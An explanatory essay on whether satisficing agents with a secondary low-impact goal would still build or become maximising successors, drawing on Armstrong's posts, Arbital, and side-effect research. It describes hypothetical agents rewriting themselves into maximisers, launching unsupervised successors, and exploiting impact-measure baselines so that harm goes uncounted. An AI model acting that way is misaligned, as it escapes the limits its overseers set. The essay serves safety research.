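# Whether a Secondary Low-Impact Goal Stops a Satisfied Agent from Building a Maximising Successor

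## What the satisfied agent is and what its second goal is meant to do

One family of proposals in AI safety tries to make a powerful artificial agent harmless by giving it two goals in a fixed order of priority. The main goal is to reach a modest, set level of success, beyond which further success is worth nothing to the agent. The second goal is to choose, among the plans that reach that level, the one that changes the world least. Such an agent would have little reason to seize factories or power stations. It is less clear whether it would have a reason to build another agent that would seize them, or to rewrite itself as one.

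In this literature, an agent is anything that can act. The agents discussed here choose among plans by predicting what each would bring about. A maximiser always picks the plan with the highest expected value of its goal, with no upper limit on how much it seeks. The expected value is the average over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it is powerful enough, its best plan is to take control of the Earth's resources for mass production and then send colonisation projects to other planets for more.

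### Ten paperclips and three plans

The following example is an invention for the sake of illustration. An agent must make ten paperclips with probability at least 0.95, and among the plans that achieve this it prefers the one with the least impact. Ten clips on the table by evening count as success, and an eleventh, or a billionth, neither helps nor hurts. The agent has three plans to choose from:

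- Plan A: it bends the ten clips itself, from wire that is already on the bench.
- Plan B: it builds a machine that makes ten clips and stops.
- Plan C: it builds a paperclip maximiser, which goes on turning matter into clips for as long as it can find any.

Suppose the chances of success are 0.97 for A, 0.98 for B and 0.9999 for C.

The ceiling is on the probability rather than the number of clips because an agent with a fixed number to make still has a reason to keep working. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes an agent whose only goal is ten paperclips. Once the ten seem to be there, it still gains more by becoming surer of them than by stopping. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the same point in a 2017 talk, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*.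 He said that a system that is 99.9% sure of success and has idle resources will always look for a way to use them to raise that probability slightly. On that reasoning, an agent with the goal "ten clips" and no ceiling on probability takes plan C to gain the last three per cent.

A capped primary goal gives no further credit once the agent reaches the set level. If p is a plan's probability of success, the agent in the example scores the plan at min(p, 0.95), the smaller of the two numbers. Plans A, B and C all score 0.95 and tie. A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option reaching a set level instead of seeking the best one. With nothing else to guide it, it could choose C as readily as A. One commenter under the forum post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* asked what such an agent does with two ways to meet its goal, and guessed that a good enough answer might make it safe.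 Low impact is a candidate answer, and serves here as the secondary criterion, the goal that decides among options the primary goal ranks equally.

A lexicographic ordering joins the two goals. Each plan gets a list of scores, and the agent prefers the plan that scores higher on the first entry where they differ, much as a dictionary orders words by the first letter where they differ. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) applies such a list of utility functions to the problem of an AI that must let people shut it down. For the paperclip agent, the list is (min(p, 0.95), −I), where I is the measured impact of the plan. The cap and the ordering depend on each other. Without the cap, plans would hardly ever tie exactly on the primary goal in practice, so the impact entry would almost never affect the choice.

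Under this ordering, the second goal can protect people only when some mild plan clears the bar. If plan A's chance of success falls to 0.94 and the agent lacks the parts for plan B, plan C wins on the first entry, and the agent never compares impacts, however large C's is.

Other designs combine the task goal and the low-impact goal differently. Armstrong and Levinstein use a weighted sum, U = u − μR, where u is the agent's task, R is the penalty for impact and μ is the penalty's weight. They bound u, at a level that is not too hard to approach, and leave R unbounded. If u runs from 0 to 1 and doing nothing scores 0 on both terms, the agent prefers doing nothing to any plan with μR greater than 1, so a large enough impact rules out a plan even when it is the only one that works. Somebody has to choose μ, however. Naiff and Goel (2023), in their review *Low-impact agency*, describe the obvious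 procedure, which is to start with μ so high that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent performs the task. They point out that this is safe only if there is a usable range between "safe and ineffective" and "harmful and effective", and that people may not be able to tell when they have left it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a strict ranking, as the paperclip agent does, but reverses the order of the two goals. Among its five components, low impact ranks above a bounded reward for the task, so impact limits win whenever the two conflict.

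Plans B and C each involve a successor (or subagent), which is another agent that the first one builds, launches or turns itself into, and that can act without it. This includes an agent that edits its own code until it is a paperclip maximiser, which is another way to carry out plan C. Successors can be hard to distinguish from ordinary mechanisms, and Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) gives a rolling boulder as a difficult case.

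### Putting a number on impact

The quantity I is an impact measure, a number for how much an agent has changed things. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split such a measure into two choices that a designer can make separately. One is the baseline, the state of the world that the agent compares with the actual state. The other is the deviation measure, the rule that turns the difference between the two states into a number.

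The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues test it in a miniature conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where a hungry customer eats a dish when it reaches the end of the belt. An eaten dish is an irreversible change from the starting state, so the agent incurs a penalty even though the customer ate it. In their experiments, agents with this baseline learned to prevent this by taking the dish off the belt.

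The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since it was started. With this baseline, the customer eats the sushi in both worlds, so the agent incurs no penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein use a version in which the agent was never turned on. To make that possible, they imagine that the start signal travels down a wire with a tiny chance of interruption, and they compare the world given that the signal arrived with the world given that it did not. The inaction baseline causes trouble when the agent is asked to change something. In another of the conveyor-belt worlds of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it is carried to the end and broken. Since the vase breaks in the baseline, the intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it survives. This gives the agent a motive to put the vase back on the belt,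 which is an example of offsetting, or undoing the later consequences of its own action.

The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing at its latest step only. The baseline already includes everything the agent did earlier, so the agent is penalised only once for each change, and it can leave the rescued vase where it is. But doing nothing for one step is not always neutral. Naiff and Goel mention a self-driving car about to enter a bend, where doing nothing means a crash, so ordinary steering counts as a very large change.

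The stepwise baseline can also miss delayed effects. If the agent sets a vase down on the moving belt, the vase is still whole at the end of that step. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on the current step, so the agent isn't penalised. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add inaction rollouts, which simulate what happens if the agent stays idle from then on. They run one simulation from the state after the agent's action and another from the state it would have reached by doing nothing, then compare the two. Switching on a paperclip maximiser is like setting the vase on the belt, since it is one small step whose results arrive later.

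The deviation measure matters as much as the baseline. In a talk at Stanford that MIRI published in abridged form as *AI Alignment*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried counting how many things in the agent's model of the world an action disturbs. This count stops distinguishing between actions once the agent learns about gravity. Waving a hand on Earth accelerates the Moon by something like 10⁻³⁰ metres per second squared, so every action disturbs everything and gets the same count. For the paperclip agent, A, B and C would then tie on impact too, and the second goal would no longer help it choose between them. Yudkowsky's next measure takes the distance between each variable's value under the chosen action and its value under a designated "do nothing" action, then adds up these distances. This at least separates ten clips from a planet made of them, though he finds faults in it as well.

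Impact can also be measured by changes in what the agent could do, rather than by changes in the state of the world. The attainable utility of a reward is how much of that reward the agent could obtain from a given state if it pursued it as well as possible. A designer can define impact as the change in attainable utility across a set of rewards. Such a measure is indexical, meaning that it depends on what one particular agent could do.

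### The hope

The usual illustration is the Sorcerer's Apprentice, best known from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and cannot make it stop. *Low impact*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a legion of self-replicating broomsticks that repeatedly overfill the cauldron, perhaps to be as certain as possible that it is full. A low-impact agent that worked as intended would have an incentive to avoid this, because it would aim to fill the cauldron with as little other impact as possible. In Yudkowsky's version, the broom also builds successors, several more agents that will fill the cauldron even if something happens to the first. It has no urge to survive or reproduce, and builds them only because they slightly raise the probability of success.

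The cap in the satisfied agent's design removes the broom's motive to bring in more brooms, because a broom that is already 95% sure of a full cauldron gets no credit for them. The second goal gives it a motive not to, because a crowd of brooms and a flooded workshop would be a large change. The same argument applies to the paperclips. Plans A, B and C tie on the primary goal, but Plan C ends with mines, factories and perhaps whole planets devoted to wire, and it changes the world far more than any other plan on the list. An agent that prefers the least impact therefore ranks C last.

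This is attractive because it requires little of the designers. They do not have to list the harms a maximiser might do, or write a rule against building or becoming one, which another commenter under *Satisficers want to become maximisers* called very tricky to code. According to Arbital, a general aversion to side effects is preferable to a list of bad effects because "have fewer side effects" may have a simple core that an agent could learn from a manageable amount of training, whereas a list has no such core and fails when the agent becomes able to affect something the list left out. Naiff and Goel add that people who disagree about values can still agree about impact. In their example, Gandhi and Hitler would both call the invasion of Poland impactful.

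The Arbital entry also discusses successors. It identifies no obvious problem with those the agent would build, apart from one puzzle about pairs of agents, provided that low impact is part of what the agent wants from outcomes rather than a feature of how it searches for plans. This is reasonable up to a point, since an agent that cares about outcomes will also care about those produced by a machine it built. However, the agent ranks plans by I, not by how much they change the world in the everyday sense, and whether I is large for plan C depends on the baseline and the deviation measure.

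### Three questions for every design

Building the successor may count as little impact under a measure that adds up displaced matter, because the maximiser of plan C may be only a few kilograms of metal and some code before anyone switches it on. The choice of baseline can make even a second full-sized agent seem to add no impact. The Arbital entry shows this with a puzzle it credits to Armstrong, in which two AIs share a task and each would take over all of it if the other failed. Each compares the world with one in which it had done nothing, finds that the other would have done almost exactly the same work, and concludes that its own impact is close to zero, although their combined impact is very large. The entry then imagines an agent that builds its own backup in a first round of work. Doing so adds no measured impact in that round, because the two agents carry out the same steps the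 one would have carried out, and the agent's measured impact is lower from the second round on.

Most of the danger in plan C comes after the agent has built the successor, so it matters whether the penalty counts what the successor does later. It does if the baseline is inaction and the deviation measure depends only on the state of the world. The world without the agent contains no maximiser, so every clip the maximiser makes is a deviation. According to *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, the penalty under such measures is the same whether the subagent is independent or an extension of the agent. With a stepwise baseline and no rollouts, the running maximiser becomes part of the baseline one step after the agent starts it, so its output from then on adds nothing to the agent's penalty. With an indexical measure, the penalty depends on the agent's own abilities, and Naiff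 and Goel note that such measures include the agent's states and actions but not the subagent's.

The option of building a successor may never matter if it gains the agent nothing on either goal. The ordering (min(p, 0.95), −I) puts plan C above plan A only if A falls short of 0.95 and C does better, or if the two tie on the primary goal and C has the lower measured impact. The second case can arise even when the successor is a paperclip maximiser, if the impact measure counts the agent's own wire-bending but not what its machine does. The agent might also want a helper to serve the second goal directly, by keeping the world close to the baseline. If A and C are exactly equal on both entries, the choice depends on how the program breaks ties, as it does for a bare satisficer.

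The example includes plan B because delegating the work need not be dangerous. A preference for B over A is odd but harmless. But B and C can look almost alike until the agent switches the machine on, and they differ only in what the machine does after making its tenth clip. A measure that ignores the successor's later behaviour can therefore give them nearly the same score, and the agent would then choose between them based on some small difference in the resources needed to build the machine.

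## A satisficer with no second goal

In October 2011 Stuart Armstrong argued that a satisficer may be as dangerous as a maximiser. The agent in his post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* values each paperclip at 1 and has a target expected value of 9. It meets the target once it is 90% sure that it has made ten clips, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. At that point it has no reason to make more clips or to keep counting the ones it has. But if the agent can rewrite its own code, turning itself into a maximiser is also a very easy way to reach the target.

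The argument starts from an inequality. U is the agent's utility, the number it assigns to an outcome (here, the number of clips), and E is the expected value. In slightly tidied notation, Armstrong's claim is:

E(U | an agent maximises U) ≥ E(U | an agent satisfices U)

The two sides of the inequality describe agents in the same position that decide differently. The maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected U. The satisficer sometimes takes another option that is good enough but has a lower expected U. Armstrong allows one exception, where other agents punish an agent specifically for being a maximiser. A commenter doubted the inequality, since a satisficer might prefer safer strategies and turn down a lottery ticket that pays off on average. Armstrong replied that a satisficer can be more cautious, but that this caution makes it worse at raising expected U. His reply answers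 the doubt, because the inequality compares only averages.

Suppose the satisficer has a strategy S that would reach the target. A maximiser in its place would do at least as well, so the satisficer could also reach the target by becoming a maximiser and letting it carry out S. Armstrong adds that S may be complicated, while an agent that already improves its own code may find it simple to rewrite itself, in which case rewriting is the easier way.

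The inequality shows only that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to the satisficer whenever S is. To show that the agent will actually become one, we need an assumption about how it searches for plans, for example that it tries simple plans first and stops at the first that reaches the target. A satisficer has no preference for less effort unless somebody gives it one. And if S is simple, such as bending ten clips from wire on the bench, an agent searching this way could find S first.

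### Sally's game show

One commenter asked why the agent would need to rewrite itself, since it could just act like a maximiser if that were the best way to reach the target. Another commenter, BruceyB, answered with an admittedly contrived example in which the agent can succeed only by rewriting itself.

Sally the Satisficer has a target of 9 paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. The show begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 clips. If she wins, the host offers her 9 clips, and if she turns those down, he offers her 10. She knows the rules in advance. Before the toss, she compares playing as she is with rewriting herself as a maximiser:

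- As a satisficer, she will accept the 9 clips if she wins the toss, because they meet her target. Her expected number is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5.
- As a maximiser, she will turn down the 9 and get 10. Her expected number is ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

Only the maximiser meets the target, so Sally rewrites herself.

The example depends on what Sally would do after winning the toss. Strictly, both 9 and 10 meet her target by then, so she might take either. If she turns down the 9 with probability q, her expected number before the toss is 8.5 + q/2, which reaches 9 only when q is 1, meaning she is certain to turn it down. She can make sure of this by rewriting herself.

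An agent that chooses a whole strategy in advance and sticks to it, as agents following updateless decision theory do, would not need to rewrite itself. It would settle beforehand on refusing the 9. Armstrong accepted the example and concluded that satisficers of this kind would often behave as maximisers already. He added that one with limited computing power might still rewrite itself as a precaution if it could not be sure of working out every correct strategy in advance. Another commenter pointed out that such a satisficer still differs from a pure maximiser, because its original tie-breaking rule applies when several strategies clear the threshold. In Sally's game only one strategy clears it, so a preference for low impact that worked as a tie-breaker would not stop her.

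Another objection was that the example switches between two kinds of agent, both of which appear in Armstrong's post. One is content when its expected utility reaches a certain level, and the other is a maximiser whose utility is capped. The objector argued that an agent content with an expected utility of 9 would be satisfied with a game worth 9, at least until it lost the toss. An agent with capped utility would value 9 clips and 10 equally. Neither would have a reason to rewrite itself, so the example works only if Sally changes from one kind into the other partway through.

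The objection succeeds for the agent with capped utility. If ten clips count as nine, the game is worth 8.5 however Sally plays it. The objection is weaker for the agent with a threshold on expected utility, because the game is worth 9 only to a player who will refuse the first prize. If Sally predicts her own later choices correctly and knows that she might accept that prize, she will value the game at less than 9.

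### Two places to put the cap

Another commenter under the 2011 post wrote the two kinds of satisficer as formulas. The threshold on expected utility is min(E[clips], 9), which averages over the possible outcomes first and then cuts the average off at 9. The capped utility is E[min(clips, 9)], which cuts off each outcome at 9 and then takes the average. The two can give very different scores to the same option:

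| Option | E[clips] | min(E[clips], 9) | E[min(clips, 9)] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine clips for certain | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Ten clips with probability 0.9, otherwise none | 9 | 9 | 8.1 |
| 10¹⁰¹ clips with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, otherwise none | 10 | 9 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| Sally's game, accepting the 9 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Sally's game, holding out for 10 | 9 | 9 | 8.5 |

The gamble in the third row is the commenter's example. It will almost certainly produce nothing, but its prize is so large that it averages ten clips. An agent with the threshold accepts it as readily as a guaranteed nine clips. An agent with the capped utility values the prize at only nine clips, so it finds the gamble almost worthless and rejects it.

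An agent with the capped utility is still a maximiser, even though the cap looks like the safer choice. Nothing caps the probability of success, so the agent prefers plan C, the paperclip maximiser with a 0.9999 chance of success, to bending the clips by hand with a 0.97 chance. According to Arbital's *Mild optimization*, such an agent will use up all the energy in the universe if, for every prospect it could bring about, there is a slightly better one that takes one more erg of energy.

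The agent with the threshold has no such motive. Bending the clips by hand gives it an expected 9.7 clips and the maximiser gives it an astronomical number, but both score 9, so it has no preference between them.

The paperclip agent's score, min(p, 0.95), has a cap both inside and outside the average. Each outcome counts only as a success or a failure, however many clips it contains, and raising the probability of success above 0.95 does not increase the score. So the agent rejects the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ gamble and has no need to build a maximiser to get from 0.97 to 0.9999. Arbital notes that a rule with the same threshold permits a mild solution but does not exclude an extreme one, since a probability of 0.99999999 is also above 0.95.

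### Indifference

The word "want" in Armstrong's title suits Sally, who can reach her target only by becoming a maximiser. It is too strong for an agent that can bend ten clips by hand, because that agent is indifferent to becoming a maximiser.

A discussion under the 2011 post shows how easy this is to miss. A commenter imagined a choice between 20 paperclips for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of an unimaginably large number and a 10% chance of none, and expected a satisficer to prefer the certain 20. The reply was that the gamble's expected utility is also above the threshold, so the satisficer could just as easily choose it and would need some sort of tie-breaker.

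The commenter then suggested that the agent would at least prefer the option that was sure to keep it satisfied. But a satisficer as defined only has to take an action that meets the threshold now, and has no motive to keep meeting it later. Adding that motive does not help much. An agent that must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold can reach the threshold and then blind itself or switch itself off, so that no new information can lower its estimate.

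By 2015 Armstrong thought the main problem with satisficers was their undefined behaviour, more than any tendency to become maximisers. In his example, an agent has to reach an expected utility of 0.5, and it can do so by pressing a button in one minute's time that makes a single paperclip. The goal does not specify what else the agent does in the meantime. It could rewrite itself as a dedicated button-presser, which would be harmless. It could become a paperclip maximiser, since a maximiser would press the button too. It could also become a maximiser of something unrelated to paperclips, as long as that agent would still press the button, or send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese and press the button afterwards. A satisficer's goal does not include doing only the minimum required, although people imagine it will behave that way, and Armstrong concluded that its designers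 have to add this requirement deliberately.

A satisficer is also free to maximise within its own reasoning. Arbital points out that at many steps, taking the highest-ranking solution would be just as easy as taking a random high-ranking one. A satisficer could therefore end up doing a lot of maximising without building a separate agent or completely rewriting itself.

Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. It is consistent because a satisficer can approve of its own way of deciding and would accept building another satisficer. It is not stable because the satisficer may accept building a maximiser just as readily. Armstrong's *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017) denies that satisficers are even consistent, since in some situations, including Sally's, they prefer to become maximisers. Arbital's description fits the more ordinary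 case, in which the agent could reach its target as it is.

The agent is also indifferent to what happens after it has finished, which one commenter under the 2011 post thought was the actual problem. A simple and effective way to satisfice is often to build a minion that gathers as many resources as it can, and the minion may carry on unsupervised once the satisficer is satisfied. Forbidding the agent to rewrite its own code would not prevent this, because it could build the maximiser as a separate machine. According to another comment, the successor need not even be a maximiser, since a self-replicating machine that makes paperclips would be extremely dangerous without coming close to maximising anything.

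Tyler, in *Stopping Superintelligence*, considers machines that switch themselves off at a set time. After people tell such a machine to stop, an army of its minions and hired help might still be working on the original task. He describes a dilemma about whether the machine should care what happens after it stops. If it does, it has a motive to build minions to manage the world in its absence. If it does not, it can leave problems behind. For example, a machine that places no value on anything after the year 2100 takes too little care over waste that will do damage after that date. His partial solution is for the machine to count its minions as part of itself, so that they stop when it does, and to keep track of its subcontractors and tell them to stop as well.

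The second half of this dilemma applies to the satisfied paperclip agent. After the tenth clip, its main goal gives it no reason to send a successor out into the world, but also no reason to recall one.

### Setting an upper bound as well

A satisficer can accept a maximiser because its target has no upper limit. Some time after the 2011 post, a commenter proposed adding one by giving the agent a score of 1 if its expected number of clips was between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. The agent would then strictly prefer to remain as it was, since a maximiser would push the expected number far above 11. Armstrong called this just a maximiser with a bounded utility function, which is not quite right because the bounds apply to the expected number of clips, not the number in each outcome.

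In 2017 he developed a similar agent, the doubly bounded satisficer, which has a utility function U and two bounds, q and r, and acts to keep the expected value of U between them. *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* tests it on a simple problem. The agent will see two numbers, x and y, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and will then choose one as its utility. A maximiser always takes the larger, which averages 2/3. If the bounds lie just either side of 1/2, choosing at random is acceptable because it averages 1/2, but maximising U exceeds the upper bound. The agent therefore has a reason not to turn itself into a maximiser of U. If the bounds lie just either side of 2/3, maximising is acceptable, and every other acceptable policy is close to it.

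Armstrong also describes an agent that takes the larger number when both are above 1/2 and otherwise chooses at random. No natural utility function would make a maximiser behave this way, which is his evidence that the design is not equivalent to a maximiser. He gives the policy's average as 19/48, but the correct figure is 25/48. The average cannot be below 1/2, because the policy never does worse than random choice. His point still holds if the bounds are set around 25/48.

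*Agents that don't become maximisers*, also from 2017, explains why the upper bound matters. A maximiser chooses policy *a* over policy *b* if *a* has the higher expected utility. A satisficer scores a policy 1 if its expected utility reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise, so it also scores *a* at least as high as *b*. A satisficer could therefore make any choice that a maximiser makes. With an upper bound, a policy whose expected utility is too high also scores 0, so the agent may have to reject the maximiser's choice.

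His example has three actions, with utilities of 0, 5 and 10, and an agent that must keep its expected utility between 4 and 6. One action, picked at random, becomes unavailable, and the agent chooses between the other two. A maximiser would average 25/3, or about 8.3, which is too high. The agent can instead plan to choose 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. Those preferences are circular, so no maximiser could have them, but following them gives an average utility of 5, as does choosing at random.

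This is a counterexample to the idea that every agent able to rewrite itself will become a maximiser. It is a poor safety measure, as Armstrong admits, because the agent can still mix an extreme policy with an inefficient one and end up between its bounds. In the paperclip case, it could build a maximiser that has a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of working and would then make 10²⁰ clips. The expected number of clips is ten, which is between 8 and 11. The bounds also apply only to clips, so the agent would still satisfy them if it made ten clips and launched a staple maximiser that left those clips alone. When a commenter worried that the agent might seize resources to be surer of staying within its range, Armstrong answered that the design neither prevented nor required this. So the upper bound excludes some dangerous plans but leaves the agent indifferent to others.

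Designers can also put the upper limit in the utility function itself, so that utility falls once there are too many clips. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers this for agents that share a pool of resources and should not take more than they need. If utility only rose more slowly, the agents would still have an incentive to keep gathering, but making it fall after a satisfactory amount might remove that incentive. However, an agent whose utility falls this way still maximises expected utility, so it has a reason to stop at ten clips but also to keep increasing its certainty that there are exactly ten.

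Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, make the agent's indifference part of the design. Their agent has to keep the expected total of one or more measures within a given set, which for a single measure is a range like Armstrong's. At each step, its algorithm picks one action freely and, where necessary, mixes in others that pull the average back towards the range. If the free choice were extreme, this could produce the kind of mixture Armstrong worried about. But designers can also add further criteria to the free choice, and one that the paper suggests is a preference for actions that avoid unnecessary side effects. For the paperclip agent, the free choice is among the plans with at least a 0.95 chance of success, and a low-impact goal is meant to make it bend the wire by hand.

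## Agents that meet a target first and then reduce impact

In March 2015, six days after his post on the undefined behaviour of satisficers, Armstrong tried to spell out the missing requirement to do only the minimum. He also wanted the agent to accept failure if success would take a large disturbance. His post, *Defining a limited satisficer*, lists properties such an agent should have. One of them concerns successors, since the agent should not effectively help a maximiser of its own goal. The post gives no rule for choosing between plans, but a commenter supplied one:

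minimise n(x) subject to u(x) > u₀

Here x is a plan, u(x) is how well it serves the goal, u₀ is the threshold, and n(x) is the plan's effort plus the harm it does outside the task.

The commenter also described a search that follows this rule. The agent considers plans in ascending order of n and stops at the first that clears the threshold. If the task is to keep a room at the right level of light, adjusting the curtains comes very early in the order. Launching a satellite to block the sun comes much later, and a mission to destroy the sun comes so late that the search will almost certainly never reach it. But ordering every possible plan is itself a large optimisation problem, and satisficing is useful because it spares the agent such problems. The commenter therefore allowed a looser order, in which n only tends to rise. The paperclip agent might then reach plan C, the maximiser, before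 plan A, bending the clips by hand, and it would stop at plan C.

Another commenter objected that the rule assumes disturbing the world takes effort. If it doesn't, a plan that makes ten paperclips and a plan that makes ten paperclips and kills everyone may be next to each other in the order, and the agent may take whichever comes first. Armstrong agreed, and said this was why he wanted to penalise the harm directly. The objection applies especially to successors, because the maximiser in plan C does nearly all the work itself. Its builder's effort is small, so n is large only if it also includes the harm the successor does later.

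### When the second goal begins to count

Suppose n is 1 for plan A, 3 for plan B (the machine that makes ten clips and stops) and 1,000,000 for plan C, and that C's score includes everything the maximiser would later do. An agent that applies the rule to whole plans compares these numbers before it builds anything. All three plans pass the threshold of 0.95, and A has the lowest n, so the agent chooses A and bends the wire by hand.

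A designer could also read "meet the target, then reduce impact" as two stages in time. In the first stage, the agent pursues its ten clips and ignores n. The three plans are equally good at this stage, so the agent may choose C just because it thinks of that plan first. If it does, the maximiser is already running by the time the agent has its ten clips and the second stage begins.

What the agent does next depends on the baseline. With an inaction baseline, it has a reason to switch the maximiser off. It may fail, because the maximiser would make fewer clips if switched off and so has a reason to resist. With a stepwise inaction baseline, the running maximiser is already part of the baseline, so switching it off counts as an enormous change, and the second goal would give the agent a reason to leave it running.

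Timing makes no difference if C is the only plan that clears the threshold. The agent then has no other plan to choose from when it minimises n, so it builds the maximiser, as it would under the lexicographic ordering. But the two rules differ when every plan falls short. If B is impossible, and A has a 0.94 chance and C has 0.945, then the commenter's rule has no solution and the agent needs further instruction. The lexicographic ordering still picks C, because its chance is half a percentage point higher.

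Armstrong wanted the agent to accept failure when success would be too disruptive, but neither rule makes it do so. A designer who wants this has to limit n as well, or rank low impact above the task as Nayebi does.

### A planner that gives up a little of its task

Researchers have built agents that work roughly this way, though most of them choose one action at a time instead of comparing complete plans. In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) rank the assigned task above avoiding side effects, but allow a slack, which is the most task performance the agent may give up to reduce side effects. They give a fuller account in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022).

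Let Q₁(s, a) be the task reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then pursues the task as well as it can. The second goal chooses only among the actions that satisfy

max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ η, where η = (1 − γ)δ

The maximum is over all actions a′ available in that state, and δ is the slack for the whole task. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Even if the agent gives up the full η at every step, its total loss is η(1 + γ + γ² + …) = η/(1 − γ) = δ, so the loss never exceeds the slack. The experiments set γ to 0.95, so the agent can give up at most 5% of δ at any one step.

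Slack is measured from the best the agent could do, while a capped goal uses a fixed number, and this difference matters for successors. The next table treats the choice between plans A, B and C, whose chances of success are 0.97, 0.98 and 0.9999, as a single step. It applies three sizes of slack, and in each case the agent takes the acceptable plan with the lowest n.

| Slack | Lowest acceptable chance if C is possible | Choice | Lowest acceptable chance if C is impossible | Choice |
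|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.9699 | A | 0.95 | A |
| 0.02 | 0.9799 | B | 0.96 | A |
| 0.01 | 0.9899 | C | 0.97 | A |

The maximiser is so reliable that having it as an option raises the standard for every other plan. With a slack of 0.01, the agent builds a maximiser if it can and otherwise bends the clips by hand.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also give a method for setting the slack, which is to solve the task once with every action allowed and once with all the harmful actions disabled, and take the difference between the two results. They prove that this is the smallest slack that avoids all side effects, where that is possible. In the paperclip example, disabling plan C leaves B's 0.98 as the best chance, so the slack is 0.0199, just enough to allow B. But this only works if the agent already knows that C is harmful.

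Their agents begin without any such knowledge and learn a penalty for side effects from feedback or exploration. In one test, an agent pushes a box across a 15 × 15 grid as quickly as possible, and pushing it over some surfaces, such as a rug, does damage. The penalty is 5 for mild damage and 10 for severe damage. In the other test, a car drives through puddles. Each move scores −1 at high speed and −2 at low speed, but driving through a puddle at high speed splashes water, with a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is nearby and 5 otherwise. Each test has five versions.

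The method worked well in these worlds. When a simulated person answered questions about randomly chosen actions, 500 answers were enough to reduce the side effects substantially. Corrections, where the person stops the agent and specifies a better action, needed fewer samples. Demonstrations were less reliable because the agent learned nothing from them about situations they did not include. As the researchers raised the slack from 40% to 100% of the calculated value, the average penalty tended to fall, while the cost of the task changed very little. An agent that instead used a weighted sum of task reward and impact did poorly with a learned penalty, though with perfect knowledge of the side effects it sometimes came close to the best possible result. Its weakness seems to have come at least partly from the learned penalty, so the experiment is not clear evidence that ranking the goals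 is better than weighting them.

The method depends on side effects appearing immediately after the actions that cause them, as they do in both worlds. The agent learns one penalty for each combination of state and action, and the researchers say that it cannot handle harm from a sequence of actions unless the harm can be divided into such penalties. Switching on a paperclip maximiser does almost no immediate damage, so the penalty would be close to zero unless the person giving feedback foresaw the later damage. In another experiment, the researchers removed the type of surface from the agent's description of the world, and the agent became worse at avoiding damage because it could not tell a rug from bare floor. This suggests that an agent whose description of the world left out its successor would have the same trouble.

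The tests do not include successors. One agent can move and push a box, and the other can drive at two speeds. The researchers also restrict the method to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, which excludes plan C. The 2022 paper adds a second agent, usually a person, who rearranges the room so that the first does less damage, for instance by removing the rug. But the first agent does not create this helper or choose its goal.

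Later work extended the approach to teams. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) combined lexicographic learning and slack to reduce side effects that arise when several agents interact. In two test domains, agents that learned to avoid these effects together did better than agents that did not collaborate. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) lets the order of ranked goals vary with the context. In principle, a designer could use this to rank low impact first in situations where the agent might launch something dangerous, but the agent would have to recognise those situations.

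### Agents that learn with thresholds

*Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021) compares several ways for agents that learn by trial and error to choose actions using separate scores for the task and for impact. The most relevant is thresholded lexicographic ordering, which *gTLO* (2022) defines as maximising the last goal on a list while every earlier goal stays above its own threshold. If the task comes first and low impact last, this is the commenter's rule applied to single actions.

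One variant that Vamplew and colleagues tested reverses the order of the goals, first bringing the impact score up to a threshold and then maximising the task reward. In one test world, a corridor of five tiles, the agent has to carry two bottles from one end to the other. Whenever it carries both at once, it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each tile in between. In one version the agent can pick up a dropped bottle, and in the other the bottle breaks. The agent usually learned a good balance between the two goals, but its learning sometimes stalled. While it was still trying out actions at random, every way of finishing the job carried too great a risk of a dropped bottle, so it stopped delivering the bottles. An agent that ranks impact first may therefore do nothing when it has no safe way to succeed, whereas one that ranks the task first goes ahead with plan C.

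The other worlds are also small grids. In one, the agent can walk around a corridor in ten moves or take a short cut through doors. The short cut takes six moves if the agent leaves the doors open and eight if it closes them behind it, as the designers want. The bottle world has only three actions, which MO-Gymnasium's *Breakable-Bottles* page lists as moving left, moving right and picking up a bottle. In the others, the agent can only walk, push a box, or open and close doors, so it cannot build anything in any of these worlds.

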